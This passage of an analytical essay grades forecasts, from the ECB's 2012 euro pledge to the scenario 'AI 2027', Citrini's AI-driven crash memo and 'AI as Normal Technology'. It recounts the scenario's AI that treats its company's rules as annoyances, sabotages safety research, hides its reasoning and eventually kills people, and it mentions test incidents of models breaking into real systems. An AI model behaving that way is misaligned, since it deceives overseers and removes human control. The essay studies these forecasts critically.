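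On the same day, Mario Draghi, the president of the European Central Bank (ECB), told a conference in London that the bank was "ready to do whatever it takes to preserve the euro" (*Verbatim of the remarks at the Global Investment Conference*, 2012). The ECB soon followed this with a programme to buy the bonds of governments in trouble, and Greece kept the euro.

A promise could help because the fear was partly self-fulfilling. Investors who think Italy may leave the euro demand more interest, because Italy might then repay them in a weaker currency. The extra interest makes Italy's debt harder to repay, which makes leaving more likely. A central bank can break this loop by promising to buy Italy's bonds.

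Bayer, Kim and Kriwoluzky, in *The Term Structure of Redenomination Risk*, measured the fear of a euro break-up by comparing bonds that a government could convert into a new currency with bonds that it couldn't. At the height of the crisis, investors demanded nearly seven percentage points more interest on one-year Italian debt that could be converted. The ECB's actions reduced this gap. But Krishnamurthy, Nagel and Vissing-Jorgensen (2017), in *ECB Policies Involving Government Bond Purchases*, attribute only 13% of the fall in Italian, Spanish and Portuguese interest rates under two ECB bond programmes to a lower risk of leaving the euro. They attribute 37% to a lower risk of default and the remaining half to the repair of a divided bond market. So the ECB probably made a break-up less likely, but lower interest rates alone don't show by how much.

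Buiter has a weaker excuse for his forecast about Greece. The Irish Times' *Buiter foresees tasty fudge on Greek debt* cites Draghi's promise in his defence, but also reports his explanation that he had underestimated how much suffering the Greeks could endure. He had expected Greece's creditors to lose patience. When Citigroup cut its estimate to 60% that October, it mainly cited a change of attitude among the euro's core members, according to International Business Times' *Citigroup Lowers 'Grexit' Prospect To 60%; Likely To Happen In 1H 2014*. Buiter's forecast was unconditional, so his 90% already had to allow for the possibility that someone would step in, and European governments had obvious reasons to do so. It was a poor forecast, though the warning may have been sound.

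To tell a prevented disaster from a mistaken forecast, we can look for signs of danger that don't depend on the forecaster's word, and check whether they faded when somebody acted. By this test, the inflation letter looks more like a mistaken forecast.

| | Break-up of the euro, 2012 | Inflation letter, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sign of danger | Extra interest on convertible Italian debt | None in bond prices, which implied low inflation |
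| Action against the predicted cause | The ECB promised to buy bonds | None; the Fed went ahead with QE |
| What happened to the sign | It shrank after the ECB acted | No sign to shrink |

Greenwood pointed out in a 2024 talk that if governments succeed in stopping crises, credit booms will seem to predict crises less well. Some of the 109 false alarms in the middle row of the banking table may have been correct warnings of crises that somebody prevented.

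If AI doesn't cause a catastrophe, people who warned of one will say their warnings led companies to make it safer, and sceptics will say it was never dangerous. Economists can't rerun 2012 without Draghi's pledge to preserve the euro, but AI companies can keep a model from before a safety fix and run the same tests on it and the fixed model. Anthropic did something close to this when it recreated its worst cybersecurity incident with older and newer models. If the predicted misbehaviour appears in the old model but not in the fixed one, the fix probably prevented it. If it appears in neither, the forecast was probably wrong, at least for models of that kind. Forecasters should say beforehand which misbehaviour they expect without the fix. Otherwise, they could count either result as a success.

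## Three AI forecasts put through the tests

A forecast can do well on one test and badly on another, so this section applies all the tests to each of three forecasts: a story about superhuman AI, a story about a financial crash caused by AI, and an essay arguing that AI will change the world slowly. The questions are the same for each: what exactly the authors claimed, by when, through what mechanism and from what anchor, what has happened since, and how the authors responded.

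### AI 2027 and its dates

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AIs do more and more of the work of designing their successors.

| Date in the story | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, appear but are unreliable |
| Early 2026 | AI makes OpenBrain's progress on algorithms 50% faster |
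| February 2027 | China steals OpenBrain's best model |
| March 2027 | AI can do any coding task that the best engineers do, faster and more cheaply |
| October 2027 | A whistleblower reveals that OpenBrain's newest AI may be working against it |
| December 2027 | The last month in which people could plausibly have kept control |
| After 2028 | In one of two endings, AI kills everyone with a bioweapon |

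The mechanism in the first half is a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. In the second half, OpenBrain trains an AI that cares about succeeding at tasks and gaining influence, and treats the company's rules as an annoyance. A committee that fears falling behind China votes 6–4 to keep using it. The AI then wins people's trust with excellent advice until it has enough robots that it no longer needs them.

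The forecast was based on a measurement by METR, which evaluates AI models. METR estimates how long a skilled person would take to do the coding tasks that AI can complete. This "time horizon" had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months after that. Kokotajlo and colleagues extended the trend and assumed that the doublings would get faster.

The forecasters called 2027 the most likely single year, which doesn't mean they thought it more likely than not. If someone gives 2027 a 20% chance and every other year less, 2027 is the most likely year, but the chance of a different year is still 80%. The forecasters' median dates were somewhat later, and they thought the events of 2027 could plausibly unfold up to five times slower or faster. So many readers missed this that the forecasters added a note about it in November 2025.

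### How the predictions for 2025 turned out

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace they had predicted in their scenario. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July as more data came in.

| Measure | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, the programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
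| Leading company's yearly revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over its closest US rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The forecast in the first row clearly missed. The best score at the time of the prediction was 72%, so AI made less than a fifth of the expected gain.

The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Counting all fifteen predictions equally gives an average of 75%, but seven of them were about computing power, which mostly grew on schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average by category, which gives a lower figure. They judged their own forecasts more strictly than most signatories of the letter to Bernanke did.

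But the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, was also grading its own work, and the descriptive predictions leave room for generous grading. The group admitted that one long passage was already true when it came out. In the scenario, 2025 also brings no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023–24, unless users provoke them. The group called Grok's "MechaHitler" episode a potential counterexample, because users had provoked only part of it.

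Most forecasters instead underestimated the speed of AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against eighteen months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had been the most pessimistic about its speed, while AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Events moved at only 65–75% of the pace the story predicted, but a reader who believed it in April 2025 would have been better prepared for 2026 than one who dismissed it.

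### A curve that reaches infinity

Kokotajlo and colleagues used a computer model to turn METR's trend into a date for the superhuman coder, the AI that appears in March 2027. In one version of the model, every doubling of the time horizon takes equally long. In another, which they thought about as likely, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, worked out what the second version implies. If the first doubling takes T months, then infinitely many doublings take

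T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = T ÷ 0.1 = 10T

The model set T at 4.5 months, which implies that AI can do tasks of any length after 45 months, however short its starting time horizon. The table uses the model's starting time horizon of 15 minutes and leaves out a further adjustment for AI speeding up its own development. The first two rows show the thresholds that two of the forecasters set for a superhuman coder.

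| Length of task AI can do | Time needed if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Time needed if each takes 10% less |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| A trillion years | 238 months | 45 months |

One Reddit user changed the starting point from 15 minutes to 15 billionths of a second. The most likely date in the full model, which mixes both versions, was still mid-2026, although the median was 2035. In the second version, the date therefore depended very little on METR's measurement and almost entirely on the 10%, for which the forecasters gave little argument and no range of uncertainty. The money multiplier had a similar fault.

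titotal allows that such a curve might be a reasonable approximation for a short period, but found no good evidence for this one. Lifland checked the critique for errors before it came out and agreed to remove one of the model's supporting arguments. By July 2025 a revised model had moved the median date back by a year and a half.

The forecast has nevertheless been more accurate than the model's flaws would suggest. By early 2026 the time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the original model in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. It was growing at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group first published, because that graph contained an error. titotal had shown that the model was a poor reason to expect fast progress, but had not shown that progress would be slow.

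### Later dates, then much earlier ones

The group has changed its forecasts several times. The table uses three milestones. An AI company with an *automated coder* would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. With a *superhuman AI researcher*, it would rather have AI do all its research than have the best human researchers work without AI. *Top-expert AI* beats the best human experts at virtually all tasks.

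| Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Around January 2026 | Automated coder: late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median), early 2032 (Lifland's) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder: mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: 50% before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: likely in 2027 (all authors). Top-expert AI: 35–65% before 2028 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the reasons for the April change. One was new measurements, which led Kokotajlo to shorten his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Another was that Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, so he lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. Anyone can check the measurements, but the lower requirement, though it may be sensible, rests on one person's judgement.

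In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly moved and that they felt somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, METR published the results of an eleven-week investigation at Anthropic. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the main figures. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (margin of error 1.5 to 2.8). Under other assumptions about how hard the tests are, the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current extra speed. 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

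Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this was five months ahead of the AI 2027 story. Even under the most aggressive version of their model, a speed-up this large by November had less than a 4% chance. They reported this failure prominently and looked for its cause, but reached no firm conclusion.

They were right to change their minds after such a surprise, but how far they should have changed them is harder to say. One of their new estimates uses only the simulated futures in which AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. In half of those, a superhuman AI researcher arrives by February 2027. But if the model is wrong about the speed-up, it may also be wrong about what happens after one. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. They agree fairly well, partly because several start from the same recent acceleration.

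Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes three objections to the new forecast:

- Anthropic may have given its researchers much more computing power for experiments. Doubling it relative to the trend would by itself make progress about 1.24 times as fast.
- Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls that AI made them up to twelve times as fast. If the true figure were even seven, the company should prefer firing 98% of its researchers to giving up AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers what they would sacrifice to keep the newest models instead of going back to an older one, their answers implied a speed-up of only about 1.3.
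- An AI that is superhuman at AI research may still lack the data to become superhuman at other work, and METR's findings are no evidence about that.

The second objection weakens the estimate of AI's share, because people judge their own speed badly. The AI Futures Project had itself cited a randomized trial by METR in which software developers took *longer* when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. But the evidence includes test scores as well as polls, and the scores did rise faster. The third objection seems the strongest, because it leaves top-expert AI before 2028 doubtful even if the measurement is right.

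Changing a forecast in both directions is not a fault in itself. Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their dates later when progress was slower than they expected and earlier when it was faster, and they named the evidence each time. The new dates are close enough that everyone will know by the end of 2027 whether the superhuman researcher has arrived.

### The part nobody can grade yet

None of these grades covers the catastrophe. In the story, by the middle of 2028 new medicines arrive every week, people who lose their jobs are happy to be replaced, and everyone laughs at the AI safety researchers whose predicted disasters have not happened. Someone living at that point could not tell from the prosperity whether the AI was helping people or waiting to kill them.

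*AI 2027* does describe two earlier signs. It predicts that leading AIs will stop reasoning in readable text by about April 2027 and think in long lists of numbers instead. It says that if the first AIs to automate research still reason mostly in honest English, misaligned aims will be much easier to notice, and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". In the story, researchers also catch an AI sabotaging their safety work. Anyone can look for both signs during 2027. Neither the Claude incidents of 2026 nor Google's tests of Gemini 4 Argon showed sabotage of that kind.

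The catastrophe in AI 2027 also depends on politics. People die because China steals a model, a committee votes the wrong way and the armed forces give weapons to an AI that they should distrust. Kokotajlo, the lead author, has a worse record on politics than on technology. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that the technical forecasts in Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario held up, but the political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly did not.

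So the good results should raise a reader's estimate of the chance that superhuman AI will be built, and therefore of the overall risk. But whether that AI would then kill everyone is as uncertain as before.

### Citrini's crash of 2028

In February 2026 an investment research firm, Citrini Research, used the same method to describe a financial crisis. *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (Citrini and Shah, 2026) is a memo dated June 2028 that looks back on a crash caused by AI working so well. Citrini and Shah call it "a scenario, not a prediction" in the opening, which OODA Loop reproduces under the same title.

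The numbers are exact. US unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from a 2026 peak of around 8,000, according to *Is the Global Intelligence Crisis a crypto opportunity*. That would leave the index at about 5,000. *《2028全球智能危机》深度研报* (2026), a Chinese summary written by an AI agent, dates the peak to October 2026. The chain of causes goes like this:

1. AI agents become good enough to do office work, and companies cut staff.
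2. People who lose their jobs or accept lower pay spend less.
3. Companies sell less, so they cut costs by replacing more people with AI.
4. Software firms, payment companies and mortgages lose value, and the losses spread through the financial system.

*Citrini Research*, a newsletter's summary of the essay, adds its comparison with the dot-com boom, when investors built far more than anyone needed. The size of the crash is plausible, because unemployment rose about as high in the Great Recession and share prices fell further. Only the cause is new, so we can learn from past crises that such a crash is possible, but not how likely AI is to cause one.

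The essay drew over 22 million views on X. Share prices fell that week, and Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. Investors had already sold off AI shares several times, so the essay may have contributed little to the fall. But a financial scenario can help bring about what it describes by frightening readers into selling.

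The trading firm Citadel Securities replied within days that the essay showed ignorance of basic macroeconomics (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*). The accounting Godley used before 2008 shows where the chain is weakest. Money a company saves on wages becomes profit for the owners or lower prices for customers. Suppose a company saves $100 in wages, and its former workers cut their spending by $90. If the owners and customers spend $50 of their gain and save the rest, total spending falls by $40. If the owners put the other $50 into data centres instead of saving it, total spending rises by $10.

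The downward spiral therefore happens only if the winners hoard their money. The Fed and the government would also have to do too little to stop it, although they acted within months in the pandemic.

This reply has the same gap as Godley's accounts, which could not show a banking collapse. Total spending could hold up in 2027 while lenders suffered heavy losses on mortgages to well-paid office workers.

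### What had happened by December 2026

Citrini's date for the market's peak looks very good so far. The Next Web reported that on 5 November the Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies, was about 12% below its October record. According to Xinhua, it was slightly lower on 4 December. But Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending and slower construction of data centres. Many of them feared that AI would earn too little, whereas in Citrini's scenario the crash comes from AI that works too well. As with the inflation of 2021, part of the forecast outcome may be happening for a different reason.

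| Step | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI replaces office workers on a large scale | Weak. Output per hour rose 2.1% in a year, at the low end of its recent range |
| Pay falls relative to the economy | Some. Pay and benefits were 49.6% of national income in the third quarter |
| Households spend less | No. Consumer spending helped the economy grow at a 4.3% annual rate |
| Unemployment of 10.2% and shares down 38% | Not due until June 2028 |

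The productivity figure comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the pay figure from the International Business Times and the growth figure from Axios. The pay figure is the best evidence for Citrini, since 2026 is on course to be the first year it falls below half since records began in 1929, but it can't show that AI is the cause. If AI were replacing millions of office workers, companies would be producing as much with far fewer people, and output per hour should be rising faster than 2.1%.

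Citrini and Shah gave no probability. Askwho, which made an audio version of the essay, notes that it ends by presenting the crash as a risk to prepare for. That is a reasonable use of a scenario, but it means nobody can fairly call the essay a failed prediction if June 2028 passes without the crash, and Citrini and Shah can't claim October's peak as a successful one.

### The forecast that AI is normal

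Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), the Princeton computer scientists who distrust extinction estimates, made the opposite case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published the same month as AI 2027. They describe AI as a tool, not a separate species. "Normal" here includes major technologies. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, lists electricity, the car and the internet as the comparisons behind the thesis.

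The technology publisher O’Reilly summarizes their argument as saying that people have to adopt an invention before it changes anything, and that economic, social and infrastructure limits slow adoption. A hospital that buys an excellent diagnostic AI still has to change its procedures, train its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes. In slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan predicts that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades". On catastrophic risks, he writes that "we have work to do but we’re on track".

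Neither prediction includes a way to measure the outcome, and "decades" could mean twenty years or sixty. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that the core of their thesis is its account of how AI and society affect each other, not any particular effect. They call it "a very weak claim" that seems almost tautological to many readers. A claim that weak is probably true but gives little reassurance about superintelligence. However, they reject a "fast takeoff", in which AI improves extremely quickly, so a fast takeoff would count against them.

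AI's abilities grew very fast in 2026. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by the LessWrong author djbinder, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. On the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

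None of this refutes a thesis about adoption, and the slow growth in output per hour fits that thesis well. But slow growth in 2026 doesn't favour either forecast, because it also fits AI 2027, in which the economy takes off only at the end of 2027.

A better test would be whether US output per hour grows by more than 5% in any year before the end of 2030, excluding recoveries from recession. Suppose someone who expects a takeoff gives this a 50% chance, and Narayanan and Kapoor give it 2%. (Both figures are invented.) The odds of the takeoff view against theirs should then rise 25-fold if it happens and fall by about half if it doesn't.

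AI companies are the hardest case for the thesis, since they can adopt their own models the day they finish training them. If METR is right, AI has already sped up their research considerably. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer with Tadepalli's third objection, that even very fast AI research may have to wait for data and experience from slower parts of the world.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that the important question is whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did. That may be right, but nobody could settle the question with evidence, and it is a poor replacement for a time frame like "over decades".

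The claim about risk has held up slightly less well than the one about speed. In 2026 Anthropic, Meta and Google all found that their models had broken into real organizations' systems during tests. None of these incidents was a catastrophe, and Narayanan and Kapoor could count them as "work to do". To make "on track" testable, they would have to say how many incidents, and how serious, would show that we are not on track.

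### Scores

The table rates the two halves of AI 2027 separately because they score so differently. It also includes Yudkowsky and Soares's book and the 2010 letter to Bernanke.

| Forecast | Can it turn out false? | Does the mechanism hold? | Starting point | Forecasters' record | Worth acting on if it may be wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: abilities | Good: many dated figures, though the timing is loose | Fair: AI speeds up AI research, but by a disputed amount | Fair: a measured trend plus an unsupported 10% | Good: 65–75% of the predicted pace | Good: early preparation is cheap |
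| *AI 2027*: catastrophe | Fair: some signs to check in 2027, but no probability | Fair: possible, but nobody has seen an AI plot like this | Poor: no comparable past cases | Poor: the 2021 political forecasts mostly failed | Fair: testing is cheap, but the pause the authors now want is not |
| Citrini's crash | Fair: exact numbers and a date, but no probability | Poor: leaves out much of what the winners and the government would spend | Fair: as large as past crashes, with a new cause | Unclear: one well-timed peak | Good: checking lenders' exposure is cheap |
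| *AI as Normal Technology* | Poor: "over decades", with no measure | Good: adoption has lagged far behind invention | Fair: sound if AI resembles electricity | Unclear: few dated forecasts to score | Fair: resilience helps anyway, but complacency could be costly |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Poor: no date and few early tests | Fair: shows a danger, not near certainty | Poor: needs to multiply any usual starting odds enormously | Fair: far too early in 2001, closer on the Olympiad | Fair: a halt is worth it only if the risk is high enough |
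| 2010 letter | Poor: no measure, date or probability | Poor: banks kept the new reserves | Poor: bond prices implied low inflation | Unclear: 23 people with no shared record | Poor: cancelling QE risked jobs, and the Fed could act later |

Careful judges could disagree about several cells. For example, one might mark down AI 2027's record because its authors graded it themselves and its best-known benchmark prediction failed badly, while another might mark it up because nearly everyone else expected slower progress and the authors' median dates were later than the story's.

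Someone who expects governments to respond slowly, or who worries more about bad loans than about total spending, could rate Citrini's mechanism "fair". The "good" rating for the normal-technology mechanism is based on the assumption that AI research will face the same limits as hospitals and offices. A judge who thinks AI research can advance quickly and then overcome those limits would rate that mechanism "poor".

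The widest disagreement is likely to be about the book. Someone convinced by the argument about having only one try would call its mechanism good and excuse the lack of early tests, because the theory predicts quiet years. Someone who thinks engineers will learn from each failure would call the mechanism poor. Neither would have to change that mark if superhuman AI researchers arrived in 2027, because their arrival would mean only that the dangerous period was closer.
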